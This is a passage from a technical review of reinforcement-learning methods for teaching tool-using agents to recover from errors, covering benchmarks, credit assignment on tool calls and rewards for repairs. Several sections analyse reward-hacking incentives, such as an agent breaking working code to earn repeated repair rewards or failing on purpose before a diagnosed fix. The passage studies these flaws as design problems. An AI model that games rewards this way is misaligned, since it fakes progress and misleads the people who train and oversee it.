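How an agent should recover depends on why the run failed. After a `NameError`, it has to correct its code. After a brief network fault, it should repeat the same call. If a service has shut down, the agent needs another tool, and if the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. ReTool's mathematics agent and the DeepCoder-MT agent learned only to revise code, because in their tasks the solution was always a better program.

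An agent can also recover from every error and still fail the task. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error. They completed 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some errors, no more than the 20.6% they completed when they recovered from none.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can change tools. Its benchmark has 830 database questions and 4,450 Python functions. The agent finds functions with a search tool and calls them by writing code. Each question has at least two solutions that use different functions, such as one function that answers it directly or two simpler ones in sequence. The software disables the first function the agent tries for a solution and returns a message that the function is unavailable, but leaves another solution available.

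Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. Three open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters lost similar proportions of their accuracy. Larger models were more accurate overall but not noticeably more resilient. All of these models are now old.

The agents' main difficulty was finding the alternative. In 53% to 66% of failed attempts, the right function never appeared in the search results, and in another 12% to 26% it appeared but the agent never used it. When the prompt listed only the functions that Qwen2.5-72B needed, disabling one had little effect. A reward for repairing calls would do little to fix this, though credit for useful searches, as in ToolSearcher, might help.

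In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguished repeating a call from changing tools. They created ToolMaze, the benchmark on which Woo and colleagues tested notes about errors. The tool faults in ToolMaze either last for one call or are permanent, and they produce either an error message or a plausible but wrong result. The table shows the success rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6, first with the ordinary prompt and then with one that warns of failures.

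| Fault | What the agent should do | Ordinary prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complete the task | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| Error message, temporary | Repeat the call | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Error message, permanent | Change tool, or stop if there is no other | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Wrong result, temporary | Notice it and repeat the call | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Wrong result, permanent | Notice it and change tool or stop | 6.0% | 25.3% |

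With the warning, Claude did almost as well after a temporary error as with no fault, so it could already retry and mainly needed prompting. The warning helped much less when the fault was permanent. Across the models tested, recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did.

Models differ in how well they replace a broken tool. When a tool broke in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro chose the intended substitute in more than 77% of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 45%. GPT-4o tended to use an unsuitable tool instead, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to retry the broken one.

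*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) has agents handle incidents in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The agents must read certain files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result. The faults include rate limits, server errors, a forged verification result and a loss of permission. To decide whether an agent has recovered, the benchmark checks the final files and issues separately from the required steps.

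Of 1,879 runs with known results, 318 ended in the correct state but did not meet the full requirements. In 311 of these, the agent skipped some of the required reading, which it could do because the prompt already supplied the text of the issue and report. An outcome reward that checked only the files and issues would have given all 318 runs the full reward.

Gupta's main experiment compared advice about the unfinished steps with a neutral reminder to take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.3 points and made no difference for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1's success was 1.1 points higher with the advice, but missing runs make that result inconclusive. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder and failed with the advice, it had hit a rate limit of one or five seconds. After the advice, it called no more tools and reported that the task was incomplete. The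 advice included an instruction to do this if a step remained blocked, so the model may have treated a short wait as a permanent block.

With revised advice, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with the neutral reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case in this experiment without the advice. An agent handles these faults by waiting, repeating a call, checking what has happened or stopping, so the result does not show how well the two models would find a different tool.

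## How failed attempts can turn training against tool calls

Rewarding only the final result can improve recovery, but it also penalises every tool call in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer, including the calls that worked. If these penalties outweigh the credit that calls receive in successful attempts, the tool calls in a batch get negative credit overall. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports this for four in five batches of a training run in which accuracy rose and then fell, and proposes a remedy called Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA).

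### Accuracy falls while tool use stays level

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on competition mathematics problems, with Python as the tool and a reward that depended only on the final answer. Validation accuracy peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500. A reference model without tools scored 35%.

| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used Python | 67.8% | 72.1% |
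| Code runs that succeeded | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per right attempt | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong attempt | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model kept using Python, but its code failed more often. Its incorrect attempts grew longer, while its correct ones stayed the same length.

### Adding up the credit on tool calls

The run used multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO), which copies each attempt's reward to each of its turns before computing the mean and standard deviation. An attempt with four turns therefore counts twice as much in these statistics as one with two.

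Suppose a model makes two attempts at the digit-sum task, and each tool call takes 50 tokens:

- **Right attempt:** the agent runs correct code and answers 115. This takes two turns and 50 tool tokens.
- **Wrong attempt:** the first call fails with the `TypeError`. The second repairs it and prints 115. A third call needlessly adds up the digits of 115, and the agent answers 7. This takes four turns and 150 tool tokens.

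Over the six turns, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.41 and the wrong one gets −0.71. The summed credit on tool tokens is 50 × 1.41 − 150 × 0.71, or about −35. The repair was what the task needed, but each of its tokens gets −0.71, the same as the tokens in the call that made the answer wrong.

The paper's Proposition 3.1 says when this sum is negative. It covers groups that contain both right and wrong answers, with a reward of 1 or 0 and an update computed on fresh samples from the current model:

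$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \hat{A}_i = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of tool tokens in attempt $i$, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole group. $M$ is the number of turns, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards over those turns. $\bar{m}^{+}$ and $\bar{m}^{-}$ are the tool tokens per turn in right and wrong attempts. Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the credit is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than right ones.

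In the example, the correct attempt has 25 tool tokens per turn and the incorrect one has 37.5. $M\sigma$ is 2.83, so the value before dividing by $N$ is again 2.83 × (25 − 37.5), or about −35.

The share of right answers affects the size of the sum but not its sign, so even a model that usually succeeds can have negative tool credit. At step 300, wrong attempts had 138 more tool tokens per turn than right ones on a dataset where 78% of attempts were right, and 185 more on another where 31% were right.

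Retries alone can give wrong attempts more tool tokens per turn than right ones. Every attempt ends with an answer turn that contains no tool call, so each extra call raises the average. In the real run, though, wrong attempts already had 24 more tool tokens per turn during the first 200 steps, when they made no more calls than right ones, so their calls must have been longer. The gap grew to 122 tokens per turn in the later steps.

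Standard GRPO has the same weakness. When it averages over all tokens, the sign of the summed credit depends on the number of tool tokens in each attempt, not in each turn. The two digit-sum attempts would get advantages of +1 and −1, and the summed credit would be −100.

### Why long attempts count for more

Averaging over all tokens also gives a long attempt more influence on the update than a short one. Suppose the right attempt is 200 tokens long and the wrong one 800. Tool calls then make up 25% of the right attempt and about 19% of the wrong one. Weighting each attempt equally would give a tool credit of (0.25 × 1.41 − 0.19 × 0.71) / 2, or about +0.11. Weighting each token equally gives about −0.035.

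The team recomputed the credit with both weightings for all 500 batches, keeping the attempts and their advantages fixed. The credit was negative in 80.8% of batches when every token counted equally, but in only 8.2% when every attempt counted equally. Most of the negative credit in this run therefore depends on the weighting.

Averaging within each attempt before averaging across attempts would be an obvious remedy, but the paper reports no training run that does this. It tests Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation and divides each attempt's total by a constant. Long attempts still count for more under that rule, and average accuracy barely changed, at 29.0% for Dr. GRPO compared with 28.6% for MT-GRPO.

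### Retries after a failed run

Failed runs lengthen the attempts that training is likely to penalise. At step 500, the model called Python again in the next turn after 89.4% of failed first runs and 11.9% of successful ones. It wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failure, compared with 107 after a success. The team's other experiments with models of this size limit each turn to 2,048 tokens, so in many of these attempts the model probably rambled until the software cut it off.

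All four models that the team examined on mathematics retried more often in wrong attempts than in right ones. The 3B model, for instance, had a retry rate of 60.6% in wrong attempts and 36.0% in right ones. Hard problems lead to both failed code and wrong answers, so these figures don't show that retrying does harm. But each retry in a wrong attempt still adds tool tokens with a negative advantage and gives the whole attempt more weight.

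### Does negative credit explain the decline?

In this run, the model used Python slightly more often as accuracy fell, while the quality of its code declined. If training had discouraged tool calls overall, one would expect fewer of them.

A uniform penalty on tool tokens mainly affects, on average, whether the model opens a tool call, since that is where it can avoid the penalty. Inside the call, the effects of equal penalties cancel on average. Suppose the model is halfway through a line of code and equally likely to write `int` or `str` next, and either choice gets −0.2. Each time it samples one, training makes the other more likely. The average effect on the code therefore depends on whether better code gets more credit than worse code. With only a few samples per problem, the cancellation is imperfect, so negative credit could still damage the code by adding noise.

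Negative credit therefore better explains why a model abandons its tool than why a model keeps using it badly. The measurements come from one run, in which negative credit and the decline occurred together. Testing whether one causes the other requires changing the credit, as TACA does.

### The three parts of TACA

**Advantage Projection** removes the negative sum. It computes the average advantage over all tool tokens in a group and, if that average is negative, adds the same amount back to every tool token:

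$$b = \max\left(-\bar{A}_{\text{tool}},\ 0\right)$$

In the digit-sum example, the average credit is −35/200, or about −0.18, so the credit on every tool token rises by 0.18. The right attempt's call goes from +1.41 to +1.59, and the wrong attempt's calls go from −0.71 to −0.53. The credit now sums to zero, and the difference between the attempts stays the same. Of all the changes that would make the sum non-negative, this shift has the smallest total squared size. But the shift doesn't separate good calls from bad ones, so the successful repair still gets −0.53, the same as the pointless third call.

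**Decision Contrast** compares attempts that used a tool with attempts at the same task that answered directly:

$$U = \frac{n}{n+\eta}\left(\bar{R}_{\text{tool}} - \bar{R}_{\text{direct}}\right)$$

$\bar{R}_{\text{tool}}$ and $\bar{R}_{\text{direct}}$ are the average rewards of attempts that used a tool and attempts that answered directly, $n$ is the size of the smaller set, and $\eta$ shrinks the result when that set is small. Suppose six of eight attempts used Python and three of those were right, while both direct answers were wrong. With $\eta = 2$, $U$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. TACA multiplies $U$ by a fixed weight, adds the product to the advantage of the marker that opens each tool call, and subtracts it from the advantage of the marker that opens each direct answer. If direct answers had done better, the signs would reverse.

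Ma and colleagues suggested a similar comparison after their bonus for using an image-cropping tool encouraged needless calls. The comparison gives no signal when every attempt in the group uses a tool, or when none does.

**Supervised Replay** trains the model by imitation and leaves the reward unchanged. The software stores tool calls from attempts that ended in a correct answer, along with the context that preceded each one. At each update, it draws up to 32 of these calls and trains the model to reproduce each in its original context. Because the software checks only the final answer, it can also store broken calls from attempts where the agent fixed the error and succeeded.

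### What TACA improved

The team trained four models on the MATH dataset, with at most six turns per attempt, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks with 32 samples per question. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | GRPO without tools | MT-GRPO | SimpleTIR | TACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.3% | 28.6% | 27.5% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.4% | 39.9% | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 42.6% | – | 46.0% |
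| Llama 3.2 1B | – | 13.6% | – | 15.2% |

The 1.5B model also improved on other kinds of tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate rose from 56.8% with MT-GRPO to 67.2%. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, reached 65.0%. On TACO, a set of programming problems, the average unit-test score rose from 42.0 to 53.7. More than half of that gain came from one of TACO's four sources, where the score rose from exactly 25 to exactly 50. Such round scores may mean that the source contains few problems.

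Much of the 1.5B model's gain on mathematics seems to have come from continued use of Python under TACA, whereas a version trained by ReTool's method largely stopped using it. Over the first 100 training steps, the TACA model used Python in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 1.5% for the ReTool version. Their training accuracy was about the same (48.1% and 49.2%), but the TACA model did better on the test benchmarks.

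*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes the same loss of tool use in an agent that answers questions about images. Its accuracy rose to 59.2% while its tool use fell to about 2% within 80 steps. The paper suggests that training favors direct answers because they are shorter and need no tool calls, but it does not establish the cause.

The late decline that prompted the work is a different failure. It began after step 200 in the 3B model, but the published training curves for TACA cover only 100 steps of the 1.5B model, so they can't show whether TACA prevents it.

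Removing one part of TACA at a time from the 1.5B model gave these averages:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 33.2% |
| Without Advantage Projection | 30.3% |
| Without Decision Contrast | 30.6% |
| Without Supervised Replay | 30.2% |
| None (MT-GRPO) | 28.6% |

Performance drops by 3 points without Advantage Projection, which is the most direct evidence that negative tool credit does harm. Any two of the three parts together gain 1.6 to 2.0 points over MT-GRPO, while all three gain 4.6, so the parts seem to reinforce one another. The team did not test any part alone, and imitating successful calls might help whether or not the credit is negative. All of the training used a single random seed.

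The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and no task needed more than a few turns. In software repair over dozens of turns, failed attempts would be much longer, so the imbalance could be worse, but nobody has tested TACA on such work.

### Softening the penalty call by call

In *TAPO*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) found the same credit problem in agents that search the web to answer questions about images. With a moderate threshold for similarity, more than half of the calls in failed attempts closely resembled a call in a successful attempt at the same question.

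The method reduces the penalty only on matching calls, and reduces it more when the match is closer and when more of the successful attempts contain the call. It can raise a call's advantage to zero but not above it, so nothing in a failed attempt gets positive credit. With an 8B model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 65.2%.

This is more selective than Advantage Projection, which raises useful and useless calls alike. It would be harder to apply to code, though. Two similar search queries usually have the same purpose, but the broken digit-sum line differs from the working one by only a few characters, so comparing their text could reduce the penalty on both.

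### Unlikely tokens and empty turns

Xue and colleagues trace collapse to the very unlikely tokens that a model sometimes writes after reading unfamiliar tool output. These tokens can cause very large updates because GRPO's clipping does not limit the update when the advantage is negative and the token has become more likely. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 between updates on the same batch, the ratio $\rho_t$ is 100, so an advantage of −1 has a weight of −100 in the update.

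Filtering out tokens with low probabilities or high ratios did not solve the problem. Xue and colleagues instead looked for void turns, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Void turns are rare in successful attempts and common in attempts that have gone wrong. SimpleTIR excludes any attempt with a void turn from the update.

| Training, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME24 | MATH500 |
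|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Low-probability tokens removed | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| High-ratio tokens removed | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Attempts stopped at a void turn but kept in training | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| SimpleTIR | 50.5% | 88.4% |

The fourth row suggests that credit assignment matters as well as unlikely tokens. Stopping at the void turn prevents further nonsense, but the attempt then fails, and training penalizes its sound early turns. Xue and colleagues attribute the poor result to this penalty. Dropping the attempt removes both the penalty and any oversized updates, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

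SimpleTIR would not help with the digit-sum example. The wrong attempt has no void turn, so it stays in the batch and the summed credit is still −35. In the tests in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, SimpleTIR did slightly worse than MT-GRPO. One reason may be that the training software used in those tests already limited the ratio to 3 when the advantage was negative, which would have closed the gap in the clipping.

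### Control tokens

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied small models that call functions over several turns. These models write special control tokens to open and close a tool call and to end a turn. As GRPO training went on, stray control tokens began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually the model mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn. The success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 3.5% to zero.

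Training had ruined the collapsed model's ability to write calls in the format it was trained on, but left its ability to choose the right call largely intact. Hao and colleagues tested the model on ACEBench, another set of tool tasks, in two formats. In ACEBench's own format it scored 24.8%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. In the training format it scored zero, while the untrained model scored 31.6%.

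Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training. After each stretch of reinforcement learning, the model imitates reference solutions to the questions on which all its attempts failed. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate to 20.0%, and adding GPT-5 mini's written reviews of its attempts raised it to 25.8%. A single round of imitation before reinforcement learning was less reliable. It brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 17.3%, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed to zero, probably because the examples did not match the format used later.

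The supervised training lowered scores in ACEBench's own format, where the two versions that alternated scored only 8.8% and 12.0%, less than half the untrained model's score. The experiments used only 300 training questions, so some of this dependence on one format may come from the small dataset.

### Whether the explanations compete

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism linking negative credit to unlikely tokens. Their search agents increasingly began wrong attempts with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts found the same documents as a search in a right attempt. Penalising the wrong attempts therefore made the right ones less likely too. As the model assigned lower probabilities to everything it wrote, unlikely tokens became common and the updates exploded.

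Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever an update makes part of a successful attempt less likely. They tried it on four models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Training collapsed within 300 steps for all four without the penalty and for none with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an average score of 48.3% with the penalty, compared with 39.6% at its best point before collapse without it.

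Negative credit and unlikely tokens can thus be two stages of one process. The accounts differ on what has to happen first. The search agents collapsed although the length of their responses hardly changed, so collapse can't require long failed attempts or retries. The control-token collapse fits this process less well, because that model opened tool calls too often, and negative credit should make it open fewer.

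Some collapses may be unrelated to credit. Training usually uses one program to generate attempts and another to compute updates, and the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that these small differences can cause collapse by themselves. Deng and colleagues argue, however, that neither such mismatches nor unlikely tokens explain why PPO stays fairly stable on tasks where GRPO collapses. ReTool, which used PPO, improved over 400 steps with a reward based only on the answer.

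A remedy's success doesn't reveal the cause either. Supervised Replay, Deng and colleagues' penalty and Hao and colleagues' supervised training all directly keep good tool calls likely, which should help regardless of what was making them less likely. To separate the causes, a team would have to track tool credit, void turns, control tokens and the probability of successful attempts in the same run, then correct them one at a time.

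## Rewarding repairs and selecting repaired trajectories

A reward based only on the final result gives the same credit to a broken line of code and the line that repairs it. A designer can try to separate them by adding a bonus for repairs, but a bonus for every repair would also reward the model for making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them. The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and choose which trajectories, or which parts of them, the model learns from.

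### Repairing a planted mistake

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, build each of their roughly 5,000 training items by taking a correct conversation with tools and introducing a mistake into one step. They call a later tool too early, repeat a call, leave out a necessary call or corrupt the arguments. A language model then writes a fake error message from the tool. For example, an agent asked for an exchange rate might find in its history a call without a date, followed by a message that a required argument is missing. The agent has to write a short diagnosis and then the corrected call. It gains nothing by making a mistake itself, because the mistake is already in the prompt.

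The reward compares the agent's output with a reference. The reference call is the original, undamaged one. A language model drafted the reference diagnoses, and two people spent 18 days editing them. The main formula is

$$R = F \times \frac{w_d\, s_{\text{diagnosis}} + w_c\, s_{\text{call}} + w_f\, s_{\text{final}}}{w_d + w_c + w_f}$$

where $s_{\text{diagnosis}}$ and $s_{\text{final}}$ measure how similar the diagnosis and the closing message are to the reference, from 0 to 1. The call score is 1 if all calls match exactly, in any order, and 0 otherwise. Parts that the reference lacks drop out of both sums. The factor $F$ falls below 1 if the agent omits a part, adds one or makes the wrong number of calls. If the result is close to zero, the reward is instead a fraction of the similarity between the two whole texts.

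A good diagnosis earns credit even when the call is wrong. If diagnosis and call have equal weight, there is no closing message and $F$ is 1, an attempt with a wrong call earns 0.45 when its diagnosis scores 0.9 and 0.15 when its diagnosis scores 0.3. When no attempt in a group gets the call right, the advantages depend only on wording. This was probably common early in training. The untrained 7B Qwen2.5 model repaired 2.4% of the test items on its first try, and at that rate 91% of groups of four would contain no correct call.

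The table shows results before and after training. The BFCL column gives accuracy on 800 multi-turn conversations, averaged over three runs. The other columns cover about 1,000 new items with planted mistakes.

| Model | BFCL, multi-turn | Repaired on first try | Repaired within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% → 7.1% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 6.8% → 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.0% → 14.9% | 2.4% → 9.3% | 8.0% → 11.4% |
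| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% → 20.8% | 9.6% → 14.9% | 10.6% → 19.5% |

GPT-4o mini repaired only 6.1% of the planted mistakes on its first try, so the test probably accepts few repairs other than the reference. Part of the gain from training may come from learning the expected format. A prompt that specified this format and asked for a diagnosis raised the share of mistakes Llama repaired within five tries from 6.8% to 12.6% without training. Training Llama to imitate the reference repairs raised the share to 16.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 26.4%.

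The BFCL gains are better evidence because those conversations contain no planted mistakes, but any training on tool calls could have produced these gains. Su and colleagues compared different update rules, not rewards, and report no run that rewarded only the corrected call. Their experiment therefore can't show whether rewarding the diagnosis helps.

### Real errors and the price of a diagnosis

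Zhang and Shou (2026), in *ReGRPO*, replace the invented error messages with real ones. They take correct steps from recorded solutions by an agent that works with images and documents, slightly change the tool or an argument, and run the altered steps. For example, text recognition applied to a photograph of a face returns nothing. GPT-4o then writes a diagnosis stating the error type, the evidence for it and a plan for fixing it.

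The agent first learns to imitate these diagnoses and the corrected steps. In the reinforcement learning stage, an attempt ends at once if its first action works. If the action fails, the agent writes a diagnosis and tries again. With the default settings, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{success}} - 0.1\,C + 0.3\,V$$

Here $R_{\text{success}}$ is 1 or 0, and $C$ grows with the length of the diagnosis and is 0 if there is none. $V$ is an optional score that a program computes by comparing the attempt with the training item. An attempt gets 0.25 for succeeding, 0.25 for using the reference tool and first argument, and 0.5 if it also contains a diagnosis that cites the recorded failure.

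The table gives the reward for four attempts, assuming that $C$ is 0.5 for a diagnosis.

| Attempt | Without $V$ | With $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at once | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Fails, diagnoses the error, succeeds | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Fails, diagnoses the error, fails again with the right tool and first argument | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| Fails with the wrong tool, no diagnosis | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With $V$ switched on, a repaired success earns a higher reward than an immediate one unless $C$ exceeds 1.5. The default settings can therefore give an agent an undesirable incentive to fail first. An arbitrary mistake would not earn the higher reward, because the diagnosis has to fit the failure stored with the training item. Without $V$, an immediate success earns the highest reward.

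ReGRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the small charge for a diagnosis stays small even when every attempt fails. Zhang and Shou report better results than the other open-source agents they compared on GAIA and on GTA, a benchmark of tool use with images. (Liang and Zhao (2026), in *SimuAgent*, use the name ReGRPO for a different method, which turns failed attempts into written hints for other attempts in the same group.)

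### Paying on the turn that solves the task

*Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic, 2025) describes an agent whose whole task is to repair a short Python program that fails its tests. The agent edits the program with commands that add, delete or replace a line, or replace a word. After each edit, the software runs the tests and shows the agent the result. The agent has ten turns and must finish with the command `EXIT`.

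The models first imitated about 35,000 demonstrations, which the team made by damaging correct programs in one to five places and recording the edits that undid the damage. The models then trained with GRPO on 9,760 harder cases, all wrong solutions written by an 8B Llama model.

The team tried three rewards for progress:

- **Solved this turn:** 1 if the program passes all its tests now and did not after the previous turn.
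- **Change in tests passed:** the increase or decrease in the share of tests passed.
- **Change in tests passed, plus similarity:** the same, with a small term for edits that bring the program closer to a reference solution.

Rewarding the agent on the turn that solved the task worked best, and rewarding it only for the change in tests passed worked worst. One reason may be that partial credit rewards trivial programs. In one task, the program must decide whether a triangle is scalene, and the right answers to the three tests are true, false and true. A program that always returns true passes two of them.

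The agent also loses 0.5 for a malformed command and 0.5 if it does not stop once the program works. The second penalty is so small that the agent can gain reward by breaking the program and repairing it again. An agent that repairs the program on turn 1 and stops earns 1. If it breaks the program on turn 2, it loses 0.5 for not stopping, but it earns another 1 by repairing the program on turn 3, a net gain of 0.5. The turn limit allows four such cycles, with `EXIT` on turn 10, for a total of 3. If the software applied the penalty on every turn after the first repair, the agent would lose 1 and earn 1 in each cycle, so it would gain nothing by repeating them.

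The update rule would reinforce breaking working code and then repairing it, if an agent ever did this. The rule adds up the rewards from each turn onwards and compares that total with the totals for the same turn in other attempts. An agent that breaks the working program on turn 2, repairs it and then stops gets 0.5 for that turn, while one that stops on turn 2 gets 0, so breaking the program would receive the positive advantage.

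Rainone and colleagues do not report any agent breaking a working program to collect the repair reward again. The demonstrations all end with `EXIT` as soon as the program works, so the models may never have tried anything else. The success rate would not expose this behavior, because an agent that repairs the program one last time and exits on turn 10 still passes. Rewarding only the first repair would remove the incentive. Rewarding the change in tests passed would also remove it, since breaking the program loses exactly as much reward as repairing it gains, but that reward trained worse agents.

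After training, the 1B model repaired 7.8% of 1,317 test programs, compared with 1.3% when the untrained model rewrote the program directly. The 3B model improved from 6.9% to 13.8%. The trained 8B editor repaired only 21.7%, while direct rewriting repaired 33.4%. Small edits seem to help models that can't write the whole solution, but they seem to hinder the 8B model, which often can.

### Keeping the cleanest successes

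In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft trained a 14B model to solve mathematics problems with Python, rewarding only correct answers. With ordinary GRPO, the share of tool calls that failed within correct attempts fell at first, then levelled off at about 10% for the 14B model and about 15% for a 32B model.

They considered a penalty for failed calls and decided against it. They argue that such terms need careful tuning, invite reward hacking and can discourage exploration early in training, when the model still reasons poorly. Their method, Resample-on-Correct (RoC), filters the attempts instead:

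1. Sample 32 attempts at each problem and give each a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer.
2. Keep half of the wrong attempts, chosen at random.
3. Keep half of the right attempts, favouring those with few failed calls and a clean format.
4. Compute the usual GRPO advantages over the 16 attempts that remain.

The chance of keeping a correct attempt is inversely proportional to a penalty score, which is the share of the attempt's calls that failed plus a term for missing or repeated answer blocks. An attempt with no calls counts as if half its calls had failed, which favours attempts that use Python successfully. Adding trivial calls would still improve the chance of selection, but only for correct attempts.

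Shang and colleagues do not filter wrong attempts this way because they want the model to learn from many kinds of failure. Another experiment supports this choice. When they dropped attempts that had hit the length limit, such attempts became more common, probably because the model was no longer penalized for rambling. They also tried filtering out repetitive attempts, but this lowered reasoning scores. The filter could not distinguish pointless repetition from a second, similar call that checked a result.

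The trained model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 after 510 steps, up from 3.3% before reinforcement learning, but that gain came from the whole training recipe. In a 300-step comparison, RoC scored higher than ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 throughout, and its responses were shorter. The share of failed calls in correct attempts also kept falling. RoC had an advantage because it sampled 32 attempts per problem and the baseline sampled 16, although both trained on 16.

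### How selection differs from a penalty

Because RoC keeps half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards stay the same. If the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are still zero, so RoC avoids the side effects that a flat penalty for failed code has in such groups.

In mixed groups, however, selection can discourage repairs more than a penalty does. Suppose the 32 attempts at a problem consist of eight of each kind in the table. The penalty column uses ToRL's reward, which includes a flat penalty of 0.5. The last column assumes that RoC keeps the eight clean successes.

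| Attempt | Ordinary GRPO | Flat penalty | RoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no failed code | +1.00 | +1.21 | +1.00 |
| Right after a repair | +1.00 | +0.77 | Dropped |
| Wrong after a repair | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.00, half kept |
| Wrong after giving up on failed code | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.00, half kept |

Under ordinary GRPO, repairing failed code gets an average advantage of 0 and giving up gets −1, so the model learns to repair. The flat penalty preserves most of that difference, with averages of −0.11 for repairing and −0.99 for giving up. With RoC, every repair that remains in the batch ended in a wrong answer, so repairing and giving up both get −1 and the model doesn't learn from this group to prefer either one.

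This is an extreme case. On hard problems, clean runs may make up fewer than half of the successes, so RoC has to keep some repaired ones. Its selection is also probabilistic, so it will keep a few repaired successes even on easier problems. The model therefore learns about repair mainly from problems on which it can't avoid errors.

### CLEANER and the rewritten trajectory

In *CLEANER*, Xu, Chen and Li (2026) object that RoC takes too long, because it samples twice as many attempts and generating attempts takes more than 80% of the time in this kind of training. They instead keep the repaired attempt and rewrite its history so that the error no longer appears.

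When code fails, the software pauses the attempt and shows the model the error. The model then has up to three tries to correct the code. If one works, the software goes back to the point of failure and inserts the corrected code there. What happens to the reasoning depends on how similar the two pieces of code are, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **At least 0.5:** the fault was probably a slip, so the software keeps the original reasoning and replaces only the code.
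- **Below 0.5:** the model probably changed its approach, so the software also replaces the reasoning with what the model wrote when it made the correction.

In the digit-sum task, the broken line `print(sum(str(2**100)))` and its repair have a similarity of about 0.74. The cleaned trajectory would contain the original plan, the line with `int()` and the output 115, but not the `TypeError`, so the model would learn to write the working line on its first attempt. Because the model wrote that line after reading the error, the software recomputes the line's probabilities without the error in the context, and training uses the new values.

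The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table compares two 4B Qwen3 models, one trained with rewriting and one trained the same way without it. The software can also rewrite errors during testing, and Xu and colleagues left this on for their main results.

| Test | Ordinary training | CLEANER, rewriting on | CLEANER, rewriting off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
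| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 56.9% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.6% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison. Most of the gain remains, except on LiveCodeBench, where the gain was small. The AIME 2025 result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At half the rate, ordinary training reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, only 1.3 points below CLEANER with rewriting off. It reached 66.9% on AIME 2024, so more of the gain remains there.

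Rewriting during the tests added little time, increasing their duration from 106 to 115 minutes. The method can also help when adopted partway through training. After 200 steps of ordinary training, the model was making 0.6 failed calls per attempt. Switching to CLEANER at that point reduced the errors and raised accuracy by 5.2 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 on AIME 2025, though the model did not catch up with one trained on rewritten trajectories from the start.

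Xu and colleagues also tried to learn from the code they discarded, by adding a training term that made each failed call less likely and its correction more likely. The model became slightly better at repairing individual pieces of code, but its performance on complex problems did not improve, and training collapsed in its later stages. Xu and colleagues suggest that many failed calls come from faulty reasoning earlier in the turn, so penalizing the call alone may only discourage the model from writing complex code. Li and colleagues had made a similar guess about ToRL's penalty.

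### Does cleaner training data weaken recovery?

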